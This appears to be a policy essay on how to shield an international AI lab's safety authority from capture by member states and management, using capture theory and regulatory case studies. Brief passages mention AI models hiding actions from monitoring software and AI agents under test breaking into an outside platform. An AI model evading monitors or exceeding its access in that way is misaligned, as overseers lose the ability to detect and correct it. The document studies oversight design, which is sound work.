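A veto could also make management more secretive. Management often has information that would make the authority's investigation easier. In the model, it shares this information only if it expects an informed authority to give it more than a fraction *e* of its preferred outcome. A management that expected 60% and had an *e* of 95% would withhold the information. If the authority could only advise, management would always want the authority to be better informed, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in a richer model. A strict disclosure rule, such as the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted,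 would make management's willingness to share less important.

### Competent or controllable

*Competence versus Control* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2020) describes a related problem called the governor's dilemma. A governor here is anyone who governs through an intermediary, as states do when they work through an international organisation. Governors choose intermediaries for abilities they lack themselves, such as expertise or credibility. The more competent the intermediary is, the more the governor depends on it and the harder it is to control. Tight control keeps the intermediary obedient but limits how far it can develop and use its abilities.

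Member states that wanted a controllable safety authority could staff it with their own officials on short postings and approve its spending item by item. Those officials would have trouble understanding a frontier model, and the lab's engineers would be best placed to explain it to them. If the states wanted a competent authority, they would have to hire experienced testers, give them long contracts and let them choose what to investigate. Many would come from AI companies or from the lab itself, and might share management's view of which risks are normal.

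Management could gain influence either because the officials know too little or because of the testers' background. States could avoid some of this influence by recruiting from universities and government testing institutes, if enough qualified people worked there.

Some measures avoid this dilemma. More computing power for tests would make the authority more competent without making it less obedient, and publishing its methods would let outside experts check its work without giving the states more control. The dilemma is most serious in decisions about staff, because the experience that makes testers useful also makes it harder for a ministry to tell whether they are right.

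### Who pays for honesty if the payer prefers silence?

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, and admit that this is an oversimplification. Making the same assumption about a joint lab's council is a bigger oversimplification. Once the authority is under the council, the council would have to make honesty worth at least 60 to the authority to match the state's offer, and the state that gains 200 from the authority's silence has a seat on the council.

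That state could also buy silence, which would be worse than refusing to pay. The share of 0.3 is based on the assumption that most of a favour's value is lost in the transfer, because favours are awkward and risky. A state that controlled the authority's official salaries could reward silence with an ordinary pay rise and present it as a reward for good performance. Hardly any value would be lost, so the state's share could approach 1 and its offer could approach 200.

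Laffont and Tirole suggest that the "agency" in their model could stand for the regulator together with the politicians on its oversight committee, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. In a joint lab, the other member states would then have to reward honesty, which they could do only if they could outvote the interested state. Under Forethought's plan the US would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block any reward that needed a majority.

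The founders could instead fix the authority's income in advance, but a rule that prevents the states from punishing a finding also prevents anyone from rewarding one. The authority would earn the same whether it reported a finding or stayed silent, so only the testers' integrity would counter the remaining offers of 10 and 20. That may be enough, because λ already includes a sense of public service and scrupulous people put little value on improper favours. But insulation then works best when the authority's members are already honest, which makes the first appointments especially important.

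A treaty could also promise the authority a bonus for each danger that outside experts confirmed. This would work well if the authority, like the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, could hide evidence but not invent it. But evidence about AI models is usually open to interpretation, so the bonus would encourage false alarms.

Restricting a benevolent Congress can only do harm in this model. Laffont and Tirole suggest that if no party is benevolent, it may be worth limiting what the regulators and their overseers are allowed to do. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions* (1989), they compared two possible mandates and found that the better one depends on how wasteful collusion is and how well watchdogs supervise. This supports rules that bind the council as well as the lab, such as a ban on changing the authority's budget while it is reviewing a model.

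### What if both sides want the release?

Two strong parties can cancel each other out only when they disagree, and here management and the state both want the model released in March. If they make their offers together, the authority faces a combined offer of 50 as a department of the lab, 70 under the council, and 30 if neither party controls reappointment or money.

Groups with opposing aims may not offset each other's influence. Laffont and Tirole add a group of local residents who suffer from the monopoly's pollution. The residents want the monopoly to produce less, while the monopoly wants to keep its extra money, but the paper calls them "objective accomplices" because both benefit when Congress knows little about the monopoly's costs. To give the residents less reason to keep Congress uninformed, Congress lets output rise when it lacks this information, which lets the monopoly keep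 more money. The monopoly gains more when the residents are better organised.

Something similar could happen in a joint lab if management wanted a release and a member state with a struggling national programme wanted a delay. Both might prefer a vague finding from the safety authority, because management could present it as permission and the state could cite the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

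Interest groups that benefit from ignorance have more power in this model, because all the agency can do for anyone is hide information. Who has a reason to influence the authority therefore depends on what happens when it reports nothing. If the release goes ahead by default, anyone who wants it has a reason to get the authority to hide evidence of danger. If the lab can release an AI model only after the authority has produced proof of safety, hiding evidence of danger achieves nothing, because the lack of proof already stops the release. But anyone who wants a delay then has a reason to ask the authority to withhold proof that the model is safe.

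Laffont and Tirole obtain a comparable result when Congress can shut down a high-cost monopoly. A low-cost monopoly then gains nothing by pretending to have high costs, so it has no reason to buy the agency's silence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar rule for AI, under which work stays stopped unless the board accepts a safety case. This would not remove the pressure completely, because a safety case is an argument that people have to judge, and a captured board could accept a weak one.

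Laffont and Tirole find that when information cannot be proved, one interest group can sometimes act as a counterweight to another. For example, a member state that feared the release could support the authority against one that wanted it. Some economists have also studied hierarchies with a second supervisor. Either kind of counterweight depends on the parties continuing to disagree.

### Capture without a bargain

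These models of collusion assume that the watchdog knows the truth and decides whether to disclose it. But testers who have worked beside the lab's engineers for three years may sincerely misread what they see. They have seen many AI models behave oddly without causing harm, so when a new one hides some of its actions, they blame a fault in the monitoring software. A larger reward for disclosure might persuade them to look harder, but they would not see this as turning down a bribe.

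The evidence Tirole cites for his theory can be interpreted the same way. The sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly told their superiors little about their shops and usually sided with the employees. Tirole takes this as a sign of coalitions held together by hidden favours, but the foremen may simply have liked the people they worked with and thought head office was unreasonable. Crozier himself thought supervisors often falsified their reports out of common sense, and even in the general interest.

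Aghion and Tirole's model comes closer to explaining co-optation, because its superior defers to the subordinate without any reward. In the earlier calculation, the authority trusted management enough to expect 80% of an AI model's value from an unread plan, so it spent 12 weeks studying a model with a one-year life. If it expected only 20%, it would study for more than 49 weeks. Testers who came to see management's goals as their own would move from expecting 20% towards expecting 80%, and would regard each shorter review as a sensible use of their time. But Aghion and Tirole's model treats this trust as fixed, and does not explain how working together raises it or how an authority could tell justified trust from familiarity.

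Tirole argues that long relationships make collusion easier, and that this may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. Rotating testers should also help against co-optation, since new testers have had less time to get used to a lab's habits. But they know less about its models, and in their first months would depend heavily on the lab's engineers to explain how the models work.

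## What happens when the body answers to member states?

Three cases, from banking supervision, chemical weapons inspection and food safety, show how member states can distort a watchdog's judgements. Theory cannot show how often this happens, and the cases are weak evidence, since all three drew attention because something went wrong.

### National supervisors vote on each other

The European Banking Authority (EBA) checks whether the national authorities that supervise banks in the EU do their job. The heads of those authorities sit on the EBA's Board of Supervisors and vote on its findings. EU law forbids them to take instructions from any government, but each runs an authority that the EBA might investigate.

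Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion of suspicious payments passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law in their oversight of the bank. The EBA opened a formal investigation in February 2019. It needed a panel made up of its chair and six board members from countries not under investigation, but nobody responded to a call for candidates, according to the minutes of that month's meeting (European Banking Authority, 2019).

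The EBA eventually filled the panel, which proposed finding that the two supervisors had committed four breaches of EU law between 2007 and 2014. The full board rejected the proposal on 16 April 2019. The EBA announced the result the next day in *EBA closes investigation into possible breach of Union law* (2019), without giving reasons.

The voting record stayed secret until October 2021. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported that only France had supported the finding. Thirteen countries, including Denmark and Estonia, had voted against it, and the other 14 had abstained or stayed away. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded that the Danish and Estonian supervisors should not have voted on their own case. Since January 2020 the EBA has required members with such a conflict of interest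 to withdraw. The rule is sensible, but it would not have changed this result, because the finding would still have lost by 11 to 1.

The votes of the panel's own members are harder to explain. Only France supported the finding, so at least five of the six national supervisors on the panel did not vote for their panel's proposal. Some may have opposed it from the start, and others may have changed their minds after hearing good arguments or hearing from colleagues.

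There were some good arguments against finding a breach. In a letter to the Commission, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), the EBA's interim chair wrote that many board members thought the directives were too unclear about supervisors' duties to support a finding of illegality. According to the minutes, *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), members also worried about judging old conduct by current standards. The board did not always side with national authorities. In July 2018 it had found that the Maltese authorities breached EU law over Pilatus Bank, although Malta voted in that case too. The Danish FSA (2019), the supervisor under investigation, took the Danske vote as a decision that it had not broken the law.

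The European Court of Auditors, which audits the spending and performance of EU bodies, was less reassured. It found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating, and concluded that national supervisors were too dominant at the EBA. Many of these supervisors had a stake in the outcome, because a finding against Denmark and Estonia might have set a precedent for cases against them. According to the minutes, some members said that similar criticism could apply to other supervisors whose banks had failed. Earlier in the same meeting, the board had approved a second term for the head of the Danish supervisor on the committee that helps run the EBA.

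Somebody clearly tried to influence the panel improperly. Whether this changed the result is much less clear, because a member with honest legal doubts would have voted the same way as one protecting a colleague.

The rejection seems to have discouraged later investigations. The Commission had asked the EBA to investigate two other money-laundering cases. The EBA took 13 months to decline one request and 26 months to decline the other, and it cited the Danske decision as a reason not to proceed. The auditors concluded that the EBA had become reluctant to investigate. Aghion and Tirole's model similarly predicts that subordinates who expect to be overruled will investigate less.

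The EBA defended keeping the vote secret, arguing that publication would expose board members to outside pressure to follow national interests. The European Ombudsman replied in *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access* that confidentiality could make undue pressure more likely, because the public could not see how anyone had voted. National supervisors already had formal control of the EBA's findings, and the panel still faced private lobbying. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that open political control reduces hidden influence, and a formal vote may do more to replace that influence if the public can see it.

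### A separate board for individual cases

Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, responded to the vote by calling on the EBA to change how it decides such cases, according to City A.M.'s *EU needs to overhaul money laundering safeguards, top official says*. Pervenche Berès, who led the European Parliament's work on reforming the EU's financial authorities, accused the national supervisors of protecting each other. In a statement on social-ecologie.eu, she recalled wanting to create an executive board with independent members.

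The EU later created such a board, but in a new body, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), national supervisors sit on AMLA's General Board, which decides on guidelines and draft standards for everyone. A separate Executive Board of a chair and five other full-time members decides individual cases. Under AMLA's (2025) rules of procedure, the supervisor from a bank's home country may attend when the Executive Board discusses that bank, but has no vote.

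The General Board can give an opinion on a draft decision about a particular bank, and the Executive Board must explain in writing if it departs from that opinion. National supervisors, who often know the bank best, can therefore argue their case but cannot outvote the Executive Board.

AMLA can also directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial groups, at least at first. This power may matter as much as the new board, because it lets AMLA act against a bank without first persuading one group of supervisors to condemn another.

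Member states keep some of their influence over AMLA. The Commission draws up a shortlist for the Executive Board, the General Board proposes candidates from it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, appoint them. Members serve four-year terms, and the Council appointed the last member of the first group on 23 February 2026 (Riehle, 2026, *AMLA Executive Board Now Fully Operational with Fifth Member Appointed*). National supervisors also lend staff to the teams that examine each bank, although an AMLA employee leads each team.

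The banks gained no vote when the national supervisors lost theirs, but they may have gained influence through the jobs they can offer. Unlike national supervisors on a part-time board, full-time members need new jobs when their terms end, and banks pay well. The regulation's drafters included a cooling-off period for this reason. Banks also pay fees towards AMLA's budget, but the Commission sets the formula, so a bank cannot withhold its fee in retaliation for a fine.

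AMLA's design suggests that a watchdog can strengthen its position against member states without weakening it against the organisations it oversees. AMLA will not begin supervising banks directly until 2028, so this has not yet been confirmed in practice. A joint lab could copy AMLA's division of work straight away, with the governing council setting the acceptable level of risk for every model and a small full-time board judging whether each model met it.

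### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to its member states to check that they have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making more. All members can vote in its Conference, which elects a 41-member Executive Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the Conference unanimously gave him a second term, due to last until May 2005.

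The United States turned against Bustani in early 2002. It paid 22% of the budget and campaigned diplomatically against him for nearly three months (Brugger, 2002). On 6 March the State Department circulated 30 complaints about his leadership, which the Acronym Institute summarised. On 21 March the US asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation, but the motion failed. The US then requested a special session of the Conference, and the OPCW (2002) announced that a third of the members had agreed. The US also wrote the motion for the Conference, which the OPCW circulated as *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect. Many European countries and India supported the motion, while Brazil, China, Russia, Mexico, Iran, Cuba and Belarus opposed it.

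The vote counts come from the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, a later ruling on the case.

| | Executive Council, 21 March | Conference, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Total members | 41 | 145 |
| In favour | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of all members: 28 votes | Two-thirds of votes cast: 37 of 55 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |
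| Result under the other body's rule | Would have passed, with 17 of 22 votes cast | Would have failed, 49 votes short of 97 |

An abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion in the Executive Council, but no effect in the Conference. A third of the OPCW's members were therefore able to remove its head, Bustani, in the Conference. He would have kept his job if 18 of the 43 states that abstained had voted no.

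The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that created the OPCW, let the Conference appoint and reappoint a director-general but had no rule on dismissal. Bustani argued that the Conference therefore had no power to dismiss him. The OPCW answered that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that justified dismissal. Several proposals for joint labs also lack a rule on dismissing the safety authority's leaders. That omission may not protect those leaders, since the OPCW's members dismissed Bustani without such a rule.

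The two sides still disagree about why the US wanted Bustani removed. The US accused him of bad management. He maintained that it was because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. Both explanations could be partly true.

The threat of dismissal may have produced concessions before anyone voted. A speech at the special session, which the Acronym Institute reproduced, quoted a document that Bustani had allegedly given only to the US on 5 April. In it, he offered to designate an American official as part of an arrangement that would make the session unnecessary. The speaker was attacking Bustani, so the account may be incomplete. If it is accurate, the US could have used its influence over dismissal to gain influence over staffing without a vote by the other members.

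Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal disagreed because the director-general was an international civil servant like the rest of the staff. On 16 July 2003 (Stanič 2004), it set the dismissal aside, reasoning that an unlimited power to dismiss would leave officials vulnerable to political pressure. It awarded Bustani lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages, well short of the €1 million he had requested and planned to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

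The ruling came almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal. His successor had been in the post for about a year by then, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The OPCW paid the damages, so the US bore only its usual share of the cost. A similar remedy would do little if the head of a joint lab's safety authority were dismissed after objecting to a model's release, because the model would have been public for over a year before the court ruled. The founders could instead require that a dismissal take effect only after an independent review, and never while the authority is assessing a release.

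### When a member state and the managers want the same thing

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle from the 1980s. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans, and a week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, which reported in February 1997.

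For years the Commission had taken advice on BSE from its Scientific Veterinary Committee, a group of experts with no power to make rules. The inquiry found that British scientists and officials had dominated the committee's work on the disease, including chairing meetings and drafting minutes. As a result, the committee's advice tended to reflect the thinking of the British agriculture ministry. Britain's influence came through staffing and information, whereas at the EBA and the OPCW a single vote decided the matter.

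Britain had a good claim to many of the seats because it had most of the cases and therefore most of the experts. A joint lab could face the same difficulty if one member state employed most of the people who understood frontier models. The safety authority would need those people, but the same few institutions might have shaped their views on which risks were normal.

The inquiry also blamed the Commission for putting the beef market ahead of possible risks to human health. The Commission's agriculture department managed that market and also ran the scientific committee. Like a lab's management, it depended on experts to warn of dangers and would have to deal with the commercial damage if they did. Between 1990 and 1994 the Commission suspended its inspections of BSE controls in Britain.

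British officials and the Commission's market managers both had reasons to prefer reassuring advice, and the committee depended on both. Neither protected it from the other, so both captured it, and they did not need to make a deal to do so. A joint lab's safety authority would be in a similar position if the largest member state and the lab's director both wanted the March release.

In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees to its consumer policy department and began recruiting their members through open calls for applications. The move reduced the market managers' influence, and open recruitment made it harder for one country's officials to dominate. One set of reforms could therefore weaken both kinds of influence, although the consumer department was still part of the Commission and the experts still needed data from national authorities.

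### Borrowed inspectors and employed inspectors

From 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons, mostly with inspectors whom governments lent to it and continued to pay. Governments employed most of the world's specialists in these weapons, so borrowing them gave UNSCOM expertise quickly and helped it expose Iraq's secret biological weapons programme. But borrowing also gave governments a way to use the inspections for their own purposes. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq, and the reports badly damaged UNSCOM's claim to be impartial.

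In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue rather than by their own governments. This removed one of the main ways states could influence them, but UNMOVIC still relied on governments for intelligence about where to look. In early 2003 its inspectors reported that they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the US and its allies invaded Iraq anyway.

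The two bodies worked in different years and under different leaders, so comparing them cannot show how much difference the staffing rule made. But the comparison suggests that employing inspectors directly can protect their findings, though it does not give the findings any influence over what states do next. A joint lab could employ its own testers if it could match AI companies' salaries. If it had to borrow some from national institutes, it could pay them itself and put its own employee in charge of each team, as AMLA does.

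### One strong state or many cautious ones?

Bustani lost his job because one powerful state organised a campaign against him. The EBA's board rejected the Danske finding without any one state leading the effort. The board's members had similar responsibilities and might have faced similar accusations later, so they had a reason to protect one another.

A joint lab could have either problem. An American-led project like Forethought's would be more exposed to a campaign by one government, while a lab run by mid-sized countries would be more exposed to governments protecting each other. Suppose the second kind of lab kept copies of its models in five countries, and the safety authority found that one country's data centre was poorly protected against theft. If the other four governments knew their own data centres had similar weaknesses, each would have a reason to reject the finding.

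Limiting each state's voting power would help against a dominant member, but not when members protect each other. Admitting more members might dilute the strongest one's power, but it could also add governments with something to hide. The better remedy for mutual protection is to take decisions on individual findings away from the council, as the EU did with AMLA. A rule against voting on one's own case is worth having, but the Danske vote shows that it may achieve little when the other voters expect to need the same favour.

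In both disputes, many states avoided taking sides. Half of the EBA's 28 national members abstained or stayed away, and 43 of the 98 states that took part in the OPCW vote abstained. A state may dislike what a powerful ally is doing to a watchdog and still not want to oppose it openly. A council's rules should therefore make it hard to defeat the safety authority when most members abstain or stay away.

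The council could let a finding stand unless a majority of all members vote to reject it. Under that rule, the 13 votes against the Danske finding would have fallen two short. Some states that abstained might have voted against it if they had known abstaining would let it pass, but if votes were public, they would have had to do so openly. The EU already uses a similar rule for some penalties on eurozone countries that break its budget rules. The council could also require the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss the safety head, which would have kept Bustani in office.

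### Is state control just accountability?

Governments that pay for a safety authority need some way to correct it. Its head could waste money, neglect the most serious risks or block harmless work, and voters have no direct way to remove an international official. Defenders of state control can reasonably argue that some apparent capture is legitimate government oversight.

The Bustani case gives them some support. In February 2001, more than a year before the dismissal, the British ambassador and other major contributors complained to him about large cuts to the verification programme, according to a written answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. In April, Britain joined another visit to press him for better financial controls. If Bustani's management was weakening inspections, states that wanted a stronger watchdog had a good reason to replace him. In an earlier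 answer in Hansard (2002), the government said he had lost the confidence of many members of the Executive Council.

The Conference's decision to dismiss Bustani cited only a lack of confidence, not a specific failure that an outsider could check. It had reappointed him unanimously less than two years earlier. The OPCW later explained that there had been no other candidate and that some members already had doubts about him. That may be true, but it does not identify what he did wrong. The OPCW then tried to keep the tribunal from reviewing the decision. An organisation that wants to hold its head accountable should let someone independent examine its reasons.

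The accountability argument is strongest when the states set their standards in advance, name the specific fault, let the head reply before they vote, and do not stand to gain from changing a particular finding. The OPCW met part of this test because Bustani had a chance to answer the allegations. The EBA's board gave detailed reasons for rejecting the Danske finding, which legal experts could debate. The main weakness in the EBA case was that the board members applying the standard might have had to meet it themselves one day.

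States can hold a regulator to account without voting on its findings. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must report every year to the European Parliament and the Council, a bank can ask five independent experts to review an AMLA decision, and the EU's courts can overturn that decision. A joint lab's council could similarly question the head of the safety authority in public, audit the authority's spending and dismiss the head for faults listed in the treaty, all without voting on whether a particular model was dangerous.

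A council would be a poor judge of a finding about work it had approved. If the safety authority reported that a training run had been dangerous from the start, the governments that authorised the run would be deciding whether they had made a mistake. The World Bank's board has a similar problem with findings about the Bank's loans, which it approves.

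## What happens when the body works inside management?

Founders who distrust the member states could place the safety authority inside the lab, either as one of the director's departments or as an outside team that sits among the engineers. Both arrangements put the testers close to the work, but only the department's staff depend on the director for pay and promotion. The records of banks, an aircraft maker and nuclear plants suggest that this dependence matters at least as much as where people sit.

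### What closeness buys

Until recently, outside testers often saw an AI model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo traces the incident to a much earlier stage of development, which a test of the finished model would not have covered. A model could also do harm inside the company before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.

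Some risks depend on the company's habits as much as on the model. Testers who have only the model cannot find out whether the monitoring software covers every place where staff run the model, or what managers do when the software raises an alarm. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to that of staff, can find out by watching and asking. Anthropic expects such evaluators to follow models through training, talk to employees and notice the company's blind spots (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, similarly said that in interviews employees tell outsiders what they are missing (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

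Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In the earlier example, the safety authority understood one model in five well enough to judge it, and management in effect made 76% of the decisions. If closeness let the authority understand three models in five, management's share would fall to (1 − 0.6) × 0.95, or 38%. The calculation assumes that the testers' goals don't change after they arrive.

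### How co-optation works

New testers do not know where the lab keeps its records or which oddities are normal, so they ask the engineers. Suppose they find signs that a model has hidden some of its actions from the monitoring software. An engineer correctly explains that the monitor often drops entries when the system is busy. The testers accept this and do not ask the next time they see missing entries. They now use the engineers' idea of what counts as a warning sign.

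They also need the engineers' goodwill. Friendly relations make it easier to get information, but they can turn into deference. The reporter Jake Bernstein described this problem among bank examiners in NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*.

Deadlines then begin to affect the testers' judgment. Once the lab's release plan allows a fortnight for safety tests, a problem found on the thirteenth day upsets the plans of colleagues the testers like. The testers start to separate problems worth a delay from those that can wait for the next version, and they let more of them wait as the release date approaches. Career prospects add to the pressure. If the lab employs most of the people in the field, a tester who may want a job there in three years has a reason not to seem difficult, even if nobody has offered one.

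The wish to keep access can influence even an evaluator with no interest in money or promotion. Suppose an embedded evaluator expects to find four serious problems over the next two years if the company renews its access, and thinks a harsh public report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Publishing that report would leave an expected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 serious problems that nobody will catch. A conscientious evaluator might soften the report unless the harsh version seemed likely to do more good than catching those problems would. The evaluator would face the same choice with the next report, so it could keep saving its criticism for a more serious problem. If the company had no say over renewal, publishing a harsh report would not reduce the number of problems the evaluator expects to find.

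### Examiners inside New York's banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises several of the largest American banks, partly through examiners who work in the banks' offices. The Fed pays these examiners, and the law requires banks to give the Fed the information it asks for. Their formal position is much stronger than that of a lab department.

In 1997 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, how to improve its bank examinations. He recommended that examiners monitor banks continuously instead of reviewing them once at the end of the year, and that they spend more time learning how each bank made its money. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee that he believed the study had significantly affected how examiners worked.

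In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to find out why its examiners had not seen the financial crisis coming. ProPublica reported that Beim interviewed dozens of employees and described a culture of deference in a 27-page report. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, and layers of review diluted their findings. Staff stationed permanently at a bank sometimes acted as gatekeepers, controlling what visiting specialists could see. One manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. According to Bloomberg News, the report also found that examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and often thought a non-confrontational style would help.

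The New York Fed hired more specialists and placed them inside the banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months.

Some of the recordings concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman about $40 million to hold shares for it, so that Santander could report a stronger capital position. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and told his staff he wanted to keep Goldman nervous. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's agreement. When the examiners met with Goldman, an executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing similar deals.

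That worry makes sense even though banks have to answer the Fed's questions, because an examiner cannot ask about a deal that nobody has mentioned. Goldman itself had told the Fed about this one. A joint lab's testers would face the same limit. Even with a complete legal right to information, they would rely on engineers to mention things the testers would never have thought to request.

Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. A week before her dismissal, her boss spent 40 minutes trying to persuade her to change that finding. She said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted it, which would have left her judgement on file beside that of her superiors.

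The New York Fed denied retaliating against Segarra. It said it dismissed her only for poor performance, and that employees had several ways to raise concerns. Some colleagues had found her abrasive. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without deciding who was right. Goldman said her concerns were mistaken, although it changed its conflicts policy after the recordings became public.

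The pressure on Segarra came from her own superiors, not from Goldman, and they may have had better reasons for it than deference to the bank. The Fed's general counsel had warned Silva not to claim powers the Fed did not have, which was proper legal advice. Silva had also watched the financial system nearly collapse in 2008 and told his team that the experience affected his judgement. Beim's interviews are stronger evidence of co-optation than the recordings, because he spoke to people across the organisation and had no dispute with it.

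A Senate subcommittee took up the affair in November 2014. According to *Senate Hearing 113-570*, former employees had also made troubling reports about the team at JPMorgan. Shortly before the hearing, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views reached senior officials. The Fed also gave a committee run from Washington more control over the supervision of the largest banks, so the people making decisions were no longer the ones who met the bankers every day. The New York Fed was already trying to rotate examiners every few years. Bloomberg News reported that a later plan to limit the closeness between banks and their regulators was dropped under the first Trump administration.

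### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers faced a harder conflict because they judged their own employer's aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, since it could never hire enough specialists to check every component. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose these employees itself, and they reported to its managers. An FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw the about 1,500 people who worked in this system.

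Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

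The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the most detailed inquiry in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's tail controls moved by themselves, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and it found no sign that any of them had told the agency. It also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

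These employees faced every pressure in the March example. Boeing paid them, managed them and set the schedule, and the MAX programme had a countdown clock in a conference room. In October 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported that it had also heard of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives, which it attributed partly to conflicting priorities.

The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. These managers did not work for Boeing, so taking the representatives off Boeing's payroll would not have been enough to protect safety decisions from the company.

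Other investigators defended delegation. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that the system was sound and warned that radical changes could damage the cooperation that aviation safety depended on. Commercial flying had become very safe under delegation. A regulator that refused all help from manufacturers would also have understood less about their aircraft, much as the governor's dilemma predicts.

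In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but took away some of Boeing's control over staffing. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually and to assign its own specialists to advise them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and supervisors who interfere with a representative can face civil penalties. The Act did not give airlines or politicians a say in individual findings.

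Boeing still paid the representatives. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new management structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. A joint lab would have the same problem if its testers worked in a department under the director, even if the council approved every appointment.

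### Inspectors who have to move on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two per site. They walk around the plant, read its records and attend its meetings. The NRC pays them and forbids them to own shares in the companies they inspect. After seven years at a plant, an inspector must move to another plant or another job. The limit used to be five years.

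The rule is meant to stop inspectors from becoming too attached to a plant, its staff and the town where they all live. Fixed salaries and conflict-of-interest rules do not address this slow form of co-optation. An inspector's replacement may also question something that everyone else stopped noticing years ago.

Each time the NRC moves an inspector, it loses their expertise on that plant. If a new inspector took a year to learn a plant's equipment and history, a post would be held by someone still learning 14% of the time with seven-year tours and 33% of the time with three-year tours. Regular moves also disrupt families, which makes experienced people harder to recruit and keep. The longer limit eased both problems, but it also gave inspectors and plant staff more time to get to know each other.

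In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. This was the worst known failure of the system, and long friendships had little to do with it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not recognised their importance. The NRC had regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, so its staff gave the owner the benefit of the doubt.

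Headquarters made a separate mistake. Staff there had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that officials had allowed this largely to spare the owner money, and had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, people who rarely met the plant's operators still gave way to them. Rotating the local inspectors would then not have helped, though a rule that kept the plant shut until its owner proved it safe might have.

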